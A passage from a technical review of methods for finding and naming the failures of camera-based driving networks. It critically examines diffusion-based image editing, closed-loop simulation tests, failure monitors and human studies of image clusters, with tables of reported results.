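Background edits under the green-light rule had the lowest pass rates, at 84.3% for the whole background and 71.4% for changes to tree density. Mozumder and colleagues looked at samples and concluded that the classifier was too strict, because the road and the objects around it had not changed. They add that the green light is sometimes hard to see even in the original image. In those images, not accelerating may be a sensible response.

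The left-steering rule's only precondition is that the car is in the leftmost lane and not at an intersection. This precondition still holds if an edit bends the road to the left and makes steering left correct. The road-mask comparison that Baresi and colleagues use could catch such edits.

### What the expert still has to supply

SeFaR does not need DeepHyperion's hand-made metrics, because an image editor can act on the word "truck" directly and a vision-language model can recognise a truck afterwards. It also needs no control points or other parametric model of the scene.

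A person still writes the first tree and decides which concepts should be irrelevant to each rule. They can get this wrong, because vehicle type, for example, is irrelevant to a rule about keeping one's distance but matters for a rule about passing a stopped school bus.

The tree also limits what SeFaR can discover. In the experiments, the first level was restricted to the concepts the expert had listed, and only the levels below could gain new ones. If the tree has no branch for the camera, for example, SeFaR will never use the editor to add dirt to the lens. Teal is a modest discovery, since it lies between two listed colours. The background tests are better evidence that SeFaR can find new concepts, because that part of the tree listed only "natural" and "man-made", and SeFaR added lighting and traffic-light poles.

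The results are also less precise than DeepHyperion's. A tree of words has no scale, so it can't show the radius at which failures begin, as a map with curvature as an axis can. SeFaR replaces the metrics and some of the lower-level features, but people still choose the main features.

### Describing groups of images in words

SeFaR describes images that it has edited, but a tester may also want to name what appears in a large collection of recorded frames. X-Cluster, which Liu, Zhong and colleagues present in *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*, does this without needing a tree to start from. One model writes a detailed caption for every image. A language model then uses all the captions to propose criteria for sorting the images, such as location, activity or time of day. For each criterion, the first model captions every image again, describing only that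 property. The language model uses these new descriptions to form named groups at three levels of detail, for example outdoor, recreation and park.

The same image therefore belongs to several groups, one for each criterion, whereas TopoMap puts it in a single cluster. Having several groups suits driving frames, where the weather, road type and traffic can each matter on their own.

Liu and colleagues tested X-Cluster on six image collections, none of them about driving. The most varied collection consists of everyday photographs for which people had listed 17 sensible criteria. X-Cluster proposed 11 of these when given all the captions, and 4 when given only one image. The score doesn't penalise useless criteria, because nobody can say in advance which ones are useless.

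X-Cluster put 61.8% of the images in the right group on average. IC|TC, a similar method, reached 62.0%, but it had to be given the criteria and the number of groups. The comparison somewhat favours X-Cluster, because Liu and colleagues scored whichever of its three levels of detail best matched the correct groups. A tester with unlabelled frames couldn't choose the level this way.

Liu and colleagues also sorted 4,100 Flickr photographs into groups and compared how often people had viewed those in each group. A tester could compare failure rates in the same way. If the network fails on 2% of frames in the "midday" group and 15% in the "dusk" group, the tester can name the difference using the group labels. The link between dusk and failure would still be a correlation, because the dusk frames may also have heavier traffic.

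### Comparing two sets of driving images

A set of images has many properties, most of them too common to be worth mentioning. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes one set only by how it differs from another. The method works with single objects instead of whole frames. It cuts out a patch containing each object and some of its surroundings, then draws a red box around the object so that the description doesn't confuse it with others on the street.

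Their best methods have two stages. In the version that works directly on images, a vision-language model looks at 20 patches from each set and suggests ten differences, and it does this three times. A second model then scores each suggestion by comparing its text embedding with the image embedding of every patch. The final score is the chance that a random patch from the first set matches the suggestion better than a random patch from the second. A score of 0.5 means the suggestion fits both sets equally well.

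Their benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, contains pairs of image sets whose true difference is known. Most of the road images come from the driving datasets KITTI, nuImages and Waymo. On sets sorted by the datasets' own labels, the top-ranked description from the image-based version scored 56% on average, with half marks for partly correct answers. Taking the best of the top five descriptions raised the score to 78%. On cleaner pictures from a web search, the scores were 73% and 88%. A language model marked the answers. On an older benchmark, its marks matched a person's in 80.3% of cases.

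These figures are for differences that appear in most of a set's images. When Truetsch and colleagues mixed unrelated images of similar objects into the sets, accuracy changed little until about half of each set was unrelated, then fell quickly. No method could reliably describe very rare differences, and rare objects matter in driving. Only 42 of the 784,444 vehicles labelled in nuImages are ambulances, or about one in 19,000.

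In a trial without known answers, Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore with pedestrians in Boston. Five of the top eight descriptions concerned construction workers or building sites, and the researchers found support for all eight in the labels or in public statistics. A company moving its cars from Boston to Singapore might therefore want to test how well they detect construction workers. The differences are slight, however. The last three descriptions scored only 0.541 to 0.547, so they are true of the sets as a whole but reveal little about any one pedestrian.

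All of this describes data rather than a driving system's errors. Truetsch and colleagues suggest splitting a collection by whether there was a close call, and a tester could similarly compare frames where the system fails with frames where it succeeds. If the failures have several causes, each makes the others harder to see in the comparison. Working with objects also suits a pedestrian detector better than a steering network, which may fail because of something without a bounding box, such as a low sun or a worn lane line.

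### When a fluent name is wrong

A vision-language model will nearly always produce a plausible answer, whether or not the system under test responds to the property named in the answer. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) gives GPT-4o a street scene with a heatmap of the regions that mattered to an object detector, and asks it to explain the detector's errors. The heatmap doesn't show why those regions mattered, so any reason in the caption is GPT-4o's guess.

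A vision-language model can report a difference between two sets of images when there is none. In AD-Diff Bench, Truetsch and colleagues shuffled pairs of sets until both halves had the same mixture of images. A method that asks the model directly, without the second scoring stage, still named the original difference in 35% of cases, although that difference no longer separated the sets. They suggest that the model recognised the two kinds of image inside the shuffled sets.

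Models also misjudge what changed between two similar pictures, and Detect and SeFaR both rely on them for that judgement. Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) test this in *VDiff-Bench* with multiple-choice questions that offer the true difference, two convincing false ones and "no difference". They report that models which handle single images well often struggle. Grok 4.3 did especially badly on changes in noise and texture, two properties that can easily affect a driving network.

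A tester can check a name statistically. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose descriptions of the images on which a detector fails, then checks whether errors are more common on images that fit the description. This check removes names unrelated to the failures, but it can't separate properties that usually occur together, such as wet roads and headlight glare.

Another approach is to generate new images from the name. *CoSy* (2024) does this for single neurons, generating images from a neuron's description and checking whether the neuron responds to them more strongly than to control photographs. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to whole vision systems in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their program, SAIA, uses a language model to form a hypothesis about which property a system relies on, then generates images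 of the object with and without that property. If the system's scores don't differ enough between the two groups, SAIA revises the hypothesis and repeats the test, up to ten times.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. But when this was tested on new images, pictures of children playing with the bear scored highest. The initial label was fluent and partly right, and only the test revealed its error. SAIA also found that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, which would matter wherever people cross without one.

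Li and colleagues measured SAIA's accuracy on 130 artificial systems built to rely on known properties, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. When the reliance was strong, a language model judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than a simpler method's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. SAIA did worse on unusual reliances, such as a glasses detector that favours young people. Li and colleagues suggest that the expectations of SAIA's language model limit what it tests. For systems that responded to either of two properties, SAIA found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after confirming the first.

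### Editing only the named property

Newly generated images with a crosswalk probably also show more junctions, traffic lights and people in full view than those without one, so comparing the two groups leaves open whether the crosswalk itself matters. To find out, a tester has to erase the crosswalk from a picture and keep the same pedestrian, street and lighting.

The edit also needs a control, because the editing process may disturb the system whatever the instruction was. For each of *n* images that the system handles correctly, the tester can make one version with the named property changed and another in which the same editor repaints the same area without changing the property. Let *m* be 1 if the system misbehaves on a version and 0 if it does not. The effect of the property is then

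(1/*n*) Σ (*m*_named − *m*_control).

In an invented example, a network accelerates in 40 of 100 images after the editor repaints the vehicle in front green, and in 9 of 100 after the editor repaints it in its original colour. Green then accounts for 31 of the 40 percentage points. If the second count were 38, "green" would be the wrong name, because the network would be reacting to almost any repainting. Mozumder and colleagues report no such control for SeFaR, but the much lower failure rate for blue vehicles is a partial control and suggests that repainting alone does not explain the result for green.

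A confirmed name can still be too broad or too narrow. The network may have learned to accelerate at green lights and respond to any large patch of green, or it may respond only to green vehicles. Painting a shop front green and leaving the vehicle unchanged would help distinguish the two. A developer would need to know which is true before choosing new training images.

A tester can check whether a colour edit changed the rest of the image by comparing the pixels outside the vehicle before and after the edit. Vehicle type is harder to isolate. A truck is taller than a sedan, hides more of the road and can look closer at the same distance, so even a perfect edit changes several properties the network might respond to. A tester could separate some of these by comparing a truck with an equally large bus in the same position.

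## What have these methods shown on driving systems?

Mozumder and colleagues found a network that accelerates towards green vehicles, but they ran it on single frames without driving a car, so the result doesn't show whether a car would have hit anything. Baresi and colleagues edited the frames while a simulated car used them to drive, which gives more direct evidence of unsafe driving.

### Editing frames during a drive

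Baresi and colleagues mainly used Udacity's simulator. Each step of a drive works like this:

1. The simulator renders a camera frame and pauses.
2. A generative model changes the weather, season or place in the frame.
3. The segmentation-based validator checks that the road has kept its shape.
4. The network under test computes its command from the edited frame.
5. The simulator applies the command in its own, unedited world, moves the car and renders the next frame.

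The simulator still computes the car's position, so testers can tell exactly when the car leaves the lane or hits something. Some newer generators also predict how a scene will move, but Baresi and colleagues avoided them because the predicted motion can be physically wrong.

For step 2, they compared the same three strategies as in their validator tests: instruction-editing, inpainting, and inpainting with refinement. In instruction-editing, one setting controls how closely the result follows the original frame, and another controls how closely it follows the written command. If the second is too high, the road can also change. For inpainting, the simulator marks exactly which pixels belong to the road. Refinement adds noise to the whole inpainted picture and then removes it, guided by the edges in the original frame, which help keep the road in place.

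Baresi and colleagues tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a vision transformer, a newer design that directly relates distant parts of a picture. They chose nine conditions and grouped them by how well an autoencoder trained on the networks' training images could rebuild the edited frames. Sunny, summer and afternoon frames were close to the training images. Autumn, desert and winter frames were further away, and dust storm, forest and night frames were the furthest.

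### Why the frames have to match

The generator's edits need to be consistent from frame to frame in a closed-loop test, where each steering command changes the next frame, but not in a single-image test. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so it might add a tree beside the road in one frame and a house in the next. If the driving network steers slightly differently for each, the car starts to weave and could leave its lane because of a change in scenery that never occurs on a real road.

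Diffusion is also slow. Baresi and colleagues dealt with both problems by distillation, which trains a small, fast model to imitate a large one. They trained 27 CycleGANs, one for each combination of condition and strategy, each on 2,000 pairs of original and edited frames. A CycleGAN does not start from fresh noise each time, so similar frames should get similar edits.

| Method | Time to edit a frame | Time for a 2,000-step drive |
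|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 15.7 minutes |
| Instruction-editing | 0.89 s | 76.9 minutes |
| Inpainting | 1.25 s | 53.2 minutes |
| Inpainting with refinement | 2.17 s | 74.1 minutes |
| Distilled CycleGAN | 0.012 s | 16.0 minutes |

Instruction-editing is the fastest diffusion strategy per frame, but drives that use it take the longest because the validator rejects about half of its images and the model has to regenerate them.

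In the main experiment, the driving networks received frames from the CycleGANs, but the people in the two surveys judged images from the diffusion models. Their verdicts on road shape and realism therefore apply only indirectly to the networks' input. Baresi and colleagues also did not measure how consistent the CycleGANs' output was from frame to frame.

### Six hundred failures

Each network drove once for each of the 27 CycleGANs, for a total of 108 drives. The table shows the number of collisions and lane departures, and the last column shows the failures under the simulator's own weather and lighting.

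| Network | Instruction-editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement | Simulator's own conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 | 5 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 | 8 |
| Total | 411 | 97 | 92 | 31 |

Baresi and colleagues write that their approach revealed 20 times more failures than the simulator's own conditions, based on raw counts of 600 and 31. They don't report how many drives produced the 31 failures. If each network drove four times, once each in night, rain, snow and fog, the simulator's conditions would have produced about 1.9 failures per drive, compared with 11.4 for instruction-editing and 2.6 to 2.7 for the two kinds of inpainting. The more realistic inpainted images would then expose only slightly more failures per drive than the simulator did.

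More than two-thirds of the failures, and 87% of DAVE-2's, come from instruction-editing, the strategy whose images people found least realistic. So an engineer improving DAVE-2 should check those images before trusting the failure count. The vision transformer's failures are more convincing because they are spread fairly evenly across the three strategies.

The failures also increased with distance from the training data, from 69 in the closest conditions to 168 in the middle group and 363 in the furthest. They also spread to new parts of the track, which Baresi and colleagues divided into 40 sectors. Under the simulator's own conditions, no network failed in more than 17.5% of the sectors, but Epoch failed in 87.5% with instruction-editing in the furthest conditions. Failures this widespread probably have more to do with the image than with any particular bend.

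The best evidence that the edited images are useful comes from retraining. Baresi and colleagues trained the networks further on a mixture of original and edited frames, then tested them under the simulator's own conditions. Misbehaviours fell by 35.2% on average, and by up to 81.7% in fog. Because the simulator rendered the test frames, the networks could not have improved just by adapting to one generator's style. DeepTheia's retraining experiment does not rule out that explanation.

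### City driving

Baresi and colleagues repeated the experiment in CARLA, a simulator with city traffic. They tested InterFuser, which drives using three cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They edited the camera images and left the LiDAR data unchanged. In ten scenarios without edits, InterFuser committed no infractions. With the edits, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, although it also had many more chances to fail across the nine edited conditions.

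Some of the 25 infractions may be sensible responses to a red light that no longer looked red. Inpainting protects the lights' pixels, but the distilled CycleGAN repaints the whole frame and could dull a red lamp or change its colour. The validator may miss this because its traffic-light mask marks where a light is but not its colour. Viewing the frames just before each infraction could settle the question.

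Editing three larger images also takes longer. A 16.6-minute drive took nearly eight hours with inpainting and refinement, and 19.9 minutes with the distilled model.

Other researchers get consistent frames by rebuilding a recorded street in three dimensions and rendering it from wherever the simulated car goes. *DecoupleGS* (2026) reports 45 frames per second with this approach in closed-loop tests of two end-to-end systems, UniAD and VAD. VAD did worse than UniAD in dense traffic.

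Simulated driving tests need realistic traffic as well as realistic images. In log replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, so a car behind will not brake when the tested car slows down. *AETHER* (2026) reports that in log replay, collisions that are artefacts of the simulation are systematically counted as the driving system's fault.

### Shadows and wet roads

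Some driving systems map the road from their camera images as they drive, and the planner uses the map's road boundaries, lane dividers and crossings to choose a path. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) look for environmental changes that make such a map wrong. Their tool, MIRAGE, searches a diffusion model of street scenes for variants of a real scene that should have the same road layout. They tested it on MapTR, a mapping network, using scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with six cameras.

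Wang and colleagues ran searches to make MapTR miss boundaries and searches to make it detect boundaries that don't exist, using 100 scenes for each goal. The percentages below are relative to the number of boundaries MapTR detected in the original images.

| Permitted change | Boundaries lost | Boundaries added |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 57.7% | 20.9% |
| Shadows | 57.7% | 23.4% |
| Wet road | 53.8% | 23.9% |

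Restricting the search to shadows or wet roads made little difference, so both kinds of change can disrupt the map. However, the search picks the most harmful shadow or wet road it can find, and ordinary ones will usually do much less harm. Wang and colleagues steered the search with a text description of shadows or a wet road, so the label "shadow" does not guarantee that the shadow alone caused the error. Confirming that would require an edit that changes only the shadow, along with a control.

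Wang and colleagues ran MapTR on 6,008 unmodified samples to see how often it fails without any search. It missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of them, though most misses were slight. They then took the 150 samples with the worst errors and gave MapTR's maps of them to a simple path planner. In the worst two of three groups, the planned path crossed a road boundary in 24% and 28% of samples. When MIRAGE's search aimed to hide boundaries, the path crossed one in 52% of scenes. MIRAGE therefore seems to worsen an existing weakness. Wang and colleagues saw similar errors under strong shadows in footage they recorded.

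They report that hiding boundaries corrupted 96% of planned paths, but this figure is less informative than it seems because a path counts as corrupted if its cost rises at all. A roadside patch from earlier research corrupted 87% of paths by this measure while changing the number of detected boundaries by only 0.06 per scene.

Two vision-language models rated 80% and 84% of MIRAGE's images as realistic, compared with 97% and 99% of the originals. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models whether a person could still see the boundary that MapTR had missed. If a shadow also hides the kerb from people, the map is still wrong, but the error is stronger evidence of the limits of cameras than of a fault in MapTR.

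The researchers also tested the images on VAD, which MIRAGE had not used in its search. VAD's planned path moved by an average of 0.54 metres on images from the search that aimed to hide boundaries. But the same roadside patch moved it by 0.46 metres, so much of this shift may be a response to any visible disturbance. The car did not drive in any of these tests.

### Traffic lights and hand-picked changes

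In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) picked twelve changes to photographs of traffic lights without using learned features. Four imitate weather and glare, three imitate camera problems such as overexposure, and five alter the lights themselves. As in DeepRoad, added weather should leave the system's answer unchanged. If the tool turns a red light green, the answer should change in the same way, so TigAug can update the label automatically.

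Four detectors were tested on two public collections of road images, LISA and Bosch. They were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses traffic lights, reports lights that aren't there or puts them in the wrong place. The score dropped by 39.8% on average. For YOLOv5 on LISA, for example, it fell from 0.615 to 0.422.

Lu and colleagues also had graduate students look through the altered LISA images for unnatural ones. On average, they rejected 27.9%, but the share varied widely. The table shows four of the twelve changes.

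| Change | Average drop in score | Images judged unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the lights | 63.9% | 32–56% |
| Motion blur | 63.5% | Under 10% |
| Fog | 50.3% | 32–56% |
| Making the lights smaller | 17.1% | Under 10% |

Motion blur is the most convincing weakness here, because the drop is large and nearly all the images look natural. But the ranking depends on the settings Lu and colleagues chose. They used one strength of fog and one of blur, and thicker fog might have ranked above blur.

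An engineer can see immediately from these results what to fix. MIRAGE needs a search and a text description even to identify "shadows" as the problem, and the description may be wrong. However, TigAug can test only the twelve changes on its list. It is also not much faster, taking 0.88 seconds per image, about the same as instruction-editing on Baresi and colleagues' computer.

Retraining raised the score on altered images by 67.5% and left the score on ordinary images about the same. The altered images had the same kinds of change that the detectors had trained on. The tests also covered only the detectors, not whole driving systems. A driving system sees the same traffic light in many frames, so missing it in one frame may not matter, but missing it throughout an approach could be fatal.

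### Sparse features inside a driving model

A single neuron in a driving model often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to try to separate them. The autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a list of features, only a few of which can be active at once, and is trained to reconstruct the activations from those features.

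They built a driving model that receives the front camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds and the route intent, which is straight on, left or right. It proposes 50 paths and selects the one to which it gives the best score. Just before it proposes them, it holds its view of the situation in 384 numbers. If *x* is the normalised list of these numbers and *W* a table of learned weights, the features are

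*z* = ReLU(TopK(*Wx*, 24)),

where TopK keeps the 24 largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. There are 384 features in all. Gagvani and colleagues grouped them in four steps, using 106,360 frames from Waymo's public driving data:

1. Discard features that are active in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of frames. This removed 125 rare features and one common one, leaving 258.
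2. For each pair of features, calculate how strongly their on-off patterns correlate over all the frames.
3. Link two features if the correlation is at least 0.35.
4. Treat every connected set of three or more features as a group.

This produced four groups with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. The other 97 features did not join any group. To interpret each group, Gagvani and colleagues looked at the 50 frames that activated it most. The four groups corresponded to driving straight slowly, driving straight fast, turning left and turning right. The groups depend somewhat on the threshold. At 0.20, nearly all the features merge into one group. At 0.40, the four groups remain but are smaller, and two tiny ones appear.

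When they assigned each frame to its most active group, the group matched the route intent 98.3% of the time. However, the rates for the separate intents (99.8% for straight on, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right) imply that between 78% and 89% of the frames were straight on, so always answering "straight on" would score at least 78%. More importantly, the model receives the route intent and the car's recent motion as inputs, so the groups recover information that it did not have to find in the image.

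Gagvani and colleagues measured how much the image contributes to the features. They ran 9,000 images with every combination of three intents and two motion histories, one stopped and one moving. The image, alone or combined with the other inputs, accounted for about 33% of the variation in the features. Intent and motion accounted for the other 67% independently of the image.

Some features do respond to the camera image. Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, keeping intent and motion unchanged. In one example, the chosen path changed from driving on to a full stop. They then raised individual features directly and checked whether the effect on braking had the same direction as the response to the edit. The directions matched in 61% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. A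 feature that reacts to a red light therefore does not necessarily make the car brake.

The four groups add little for testing, because a tester can already sort frames by speed and turn direction without examining the model's internals. It might be more useful to take frames with the same speed and turn direction and group them by the remaining differences in their features. TopoMap's nine clusters of Udacity frames avoid this particular problem because they come from the images alone.

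### Does unfamiliar mean dangerous?

Several tools in earlier sections search for errors among rare or distant codes. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested a related idea for failure monitors, which are programs that warn of a likely error while a system is running. The tests used LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans a path.

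First, they measured how unusual each frame's internal features were compared with those in the training data, without using failure labels. Next, they trained small networks to predict failure from the internal features. Finally, they trained other networks on information available without access to the system's internals. For LaneSegNet, this was its predicted lanes, and for VAD, it was the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path.

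The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen failing frame gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Failure | Best novelty score | Trained on internal features | Trained on outside information | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet misplaces lanes | 0.729 | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD's path is over 2 m from the human driver's on average, or causes a collision | 0.526 | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
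| VAD's path touches a road boundary | – | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD's path passes within 1 m of another road user | – | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

Novelty helped somewhat for LaneSegNet but hardly at all for VAD, whose front-camera features scored 0.500. The internal features did contain information about VAD's failures, but a monitor had to learn from labelled failures to find it. Even then, adding the internal features to the outside information brought no statistically clear gain. In one comparison for LaneSegNet, the change was −0.014 (95% interval −0.035 to 0.008), so a small benefit remains possible.

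The comparison is a little unfair for the first kind of VAD failure, because the planned path helps determine whether the path is wrong. The last two rows don't have this problem, since they depend on boundaries and road users that the outside monitor had no access to, but the internal features still had no clear advantage.

Advani and colleagues also found why some scores were so high. A monitor given only the driving command scored 0.795 on errors in VAD's direction of travel. These errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well by recognising turns. Within sharp turns, all the monitors scored close to chance.

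### Searching a learned space for failures

A cluster of driving frames with many failures could be misleading in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that a system fails on 10% of straight frames and 50% of turning frames. In a cell where three-quarters of the frames show turns, a tester should expect 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40% failures. If the actual rate is 42%, the tester has learned almost nothing new from the cell's learned features, but if it is 65%, something besides turning is probably also causing failures. Testers could make this comparison for every cell with little effort, because they already know the speed and steering for each frame.

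The result for VAD is also a reason not to generate images just because their codes are rare. Baresi and colleagues found that the networks they tested failed more often as images moved further from the training data, but their generated images, such as dust storms, were much further from normal driving than VAD's frames, which were ordinary recordings. Some of the generated images were also unrealistic. Distance from the training data may matter only when it is large, and generated images are hardest to trust at those distances.

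Learned spaces can still be useful for testing despite the audit's results on monitoring. A monitor can detect a problem from the planned path, but a test generator can't decode that path into a new street scene. To choose which recorded frames to inspect, though, a tester should first try a simple ranking based on the system's outputs and use the learned features only if they improve on it.

*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) simulates driving entirely within the learned space and generates no images. It predicts the driving system's next internal code from the previous one and a symbolic description of the scene, then passes the prediction to the part of the system that plans the drive. Each step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds. This combines a learned space with closed-loop driving and avoids flicker and other rendering flaws. But a tester who finds a failure has no image to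 inspect, and an inaccurate prediction could have caused the failure. *FlowSim* also differs in purpose from DeepTheia, which uses a learned space to organise tests.

### What practitioners think

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked people at a large carmaker what they need from research on testing. A small group proposed twelve questions, and five people rated them from 1 to 5. Two questions about testing end-to-end systems scored highest, at 4.4. Next, at 4.2, was the question of how to establish that simulators, including diffusion-based ones, are credible.

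The researchers then chose 17 papers on the top two questions and presented them to 21 practitioners. Three of the papers use diffusion to produce driving images or video. The practitioners liked CADiffusion, which edits lane markings in road images, because testers can control exactly what changes. In a car with several kinds of sensor, testers could disturb only the camera input and see how the rest of the system responds. The practitioners found SafeMVDrive, which generates video of dangerous traffic from several cameras, promising but hard to adopt because it has many parts. They had the same concern about a third tool, which feeds generated images back to the driving system, and wanted to know whether it could also produce LiDAR data.

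They cared about realism throughout. They doubted that pixel-level disturbances resemble anything a camera would record, but they took a paper about patterns on pedestrians' clothing seriously because they had seen clothing colours make a system miss people.

The practitioners all work for one company, and they commented on presentations of the tools without trying them. None of the 17 papers organises images by learned features, so the review contains no direct opinion on maps like DeepTheia's. One of the obstacles would still apply to such maps. Many of the company's test scenarios are recordings that its engineers can't yet search or modify freely, and Song and colleagues report that the practitioners want a common framework for comparing methods before they invest in one.

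## Do people recognise the discovered groups as meaningful?

The evidence on whether people can make sense of automatically discovered groups comes mostly from studies with digits or everyday photographs. These studies use similar words, such as cohesive, coherent and understandable, for results that differ a good deal. Four claims need separate evidence:

- The images in a group look alike.
- People can sort new images into the right group.
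- People can say what the images in a group have in common.
- That shared property causes the system's failures.

The frames in a group may look alike and be easy to describe without showing why the network fails. For example, they may all show a wet road at dusk, while the network fails because of the low light and would fail on a dry road too. Frames from different streets may hardly look alike, but if they all contain a worn lane line, they would still point an engineer to the fault.

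### Four images from one cell

DeepTheia puts images in the same cell if a network's activations for them are similar. Zohdinasab and colleagues ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one with digits and one with ImageNet photographs, to find out whether people see the similarity too. For each survey they picked ten cells at random and took four images from each. They also made ten comparison groups of four images, drawn from cells at least nine apart on the 25-by-25 map. Participants saw one group of each kind side by side, in random order, and either chose the one whose images were more similar to each other or answered that there was no difference.

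An eleventh question checked whether participants were paying attention. It showed the same images on both sides, so only "no difference" was correct, and the researchers rejected everyone who answered otherwise. A person clicking at random would still pass one time in three. The researchers also admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks.

| Survey | Cell more similar | Random group more similar | No difference |
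|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 78.25% | 4.00% | 18.50% |
| ImageNet | 78.25% | 8.75% | 13.00% |

Each survey had 40 participants, so 78.25% means 313 of 400 comparisons. The digit percentages add up to 100.75%, so one of them must be slightly wrong. With three possible answers, random clicking would favour the cell a third of the time. Undecided participants could also choose "no difference" instead of guessing. If the ImageNet participants had needed to choose a side and had split their undecided answers evenly, the cell's share would have been about 85%.

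However, comparing against images from distant cells makes the test easy. Nine was the largest distance at which the researchers could form ten comparison groups, so these groups were about as mixed as the map allowed. Even if the cells had been much larger, four images from one cell would probably still have looked more alike than four from distant parts of the map. The result therefore supports the map's overall layout more than the borders between its cells. A harder test would compare four images from one cell with one image from each of four neighbouring cells. If people couldn't tell these groups apart, a tester could merge the cells without losing any difference a person would notice.

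Shared ancestry may also have helped. DeepTheia creates images by altering earlier ones, so four images in one cell could be variations on a single pizza, while images from distant cells are more likely to come from different pizzas. Zohdinasab and colleagues do not say whether they excluded images with a common ancestor. Driving frames recorded moments apart would cause the same problem.

The 400 comparisons in each survey also cover only ten cells. The 78.25% result could mean that all ten were fairly convincing, or that eight were obvious and two were no better than random images. The significance test treats the 40 responses as independent, so it indicates that other people would probably judge these cells similarly, but it can't show that other cells would do as well.

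Zohdinasab's thesis presents this experiment as a test of "understandability". The later article calls it cohesiveness, which is more accurate because participants did not have to say what a group had in common. The article's abstract still describes the groups as understandable to humans in over 78% of cases.

### Sorting new images into clusters

De Vita and colleagues gave people a harder task. The researchers ranked pairs of TopoMap clusters by how well TopoMap's network distinguishes them, and took pairs from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. For each pair, participants looked at 15 example images from each cluster and then sorted 20 new images, ten from each. They also rated the difficulty from 1 to 5, where a high rating meant that their choices felt arbitrary.

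Each questionnaire had 15 pairs and a hidden attention check, such as separating copies of a bold 2 from narrow, slanted 0s. Two questionnaires used MNIST digits and two used CIFAR-10 photographs, and each received 20 valid responses. De Vita and colleagues then calculated how closely people's accuracy and difficulty ratings followed a neural network's accuracy, measured in three ways.

| Network accuracy measured on | Digits: human accuracy | Digits: rated difficulty | CIFAR-10: human accuracy | CIFAR-10: rated difficulty |
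|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair, using TopoMap's network | 0.735 | −0.691 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| The pair, using a network trained only on that pair | 0.736 | −0.631 | 0.401 | 0.050 |
| The images people sorted, using the same pair-only network | 0.622 | −0.585 | 0.347 | −0.050 |

On digits, people were more accurate on pairs that TopoMap's network separated well, and found those pairs easier. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the network's accuracy and people's accuracy was only 0.351 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). People's difficulty ratings for CIFAR-10 showed no relation to the network's accuracy.

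Each correlation is based on just 30 pairs of clusters, from two questionnaires of 15 pairs each. The standard 95% interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.87 for digits and from −0.01 to 0.63 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore compatible with no relation or with a fairly strong one.

A correlation also doesn't measure how well people sorted the images. De Vita and colleagues list averages of about 0.92 for digits and 0.86 for CIFAR-10, but these vary slightly with the network measure, so they can't be the participants' accuracy alone.

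The pairs appear to come from the maps that TopoMap had already selected as the best, where even the hardest pair scored 0.941 for digits and 0.919 for CIFAR-10. If so, people never saw clusters that the network had real trouble separating. TopoMap uses the network's score to choose between whole maps, but the study did not test whether people would find the rejected maps harder. The narrow range of scores may also have weakened the correlation on CIFAR-10.

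### What people looked at

Participants could indicate how they had sorted the images, and many gave more than one strategy. For digits, 73% used the digit's value, 65% its boldness and 58% its orientation. For CIFAR-10, 83% used the subject of the photograph and 60% its colour.

The popularity of digit value suggests a simple explanation for the strong correlation on digits. TopoMap had made 90 clusters for ten digits, so the two clusters in many pairs probably contained mostly different digits. People and networks can easily separate 3s from 7s, but would have more trouble with two clusters of slightly different 7s. The correlation may largely reflect this difference in difficulty, and a tester who wants to know why a classifier misreads some 7s learns little from it. Comparing only clusters with the same main digit would show whether people can recognise the finer groups.

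On CIFAR-10, the most popular strategy was probably a poor one. TopoMap had computed the embeddings by principal component analysis of the pixels, which mainly captures large areas of colour and brightness. De Vita and colleagues note that the resulting clusters generally mix several classes. A participant who separated the ships from the horses was therefore looking for a difference that often did not exist between the clusters.

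People were also poor judges of their own performance on these photographs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between how hard they rated a pair and how accurately they sorted it was weak and not significant (−0.288, *p* = 0.12), compared with −0.634 on digits. An engineer who feels sure about a cluster of complex images may therefore be wrong about it.

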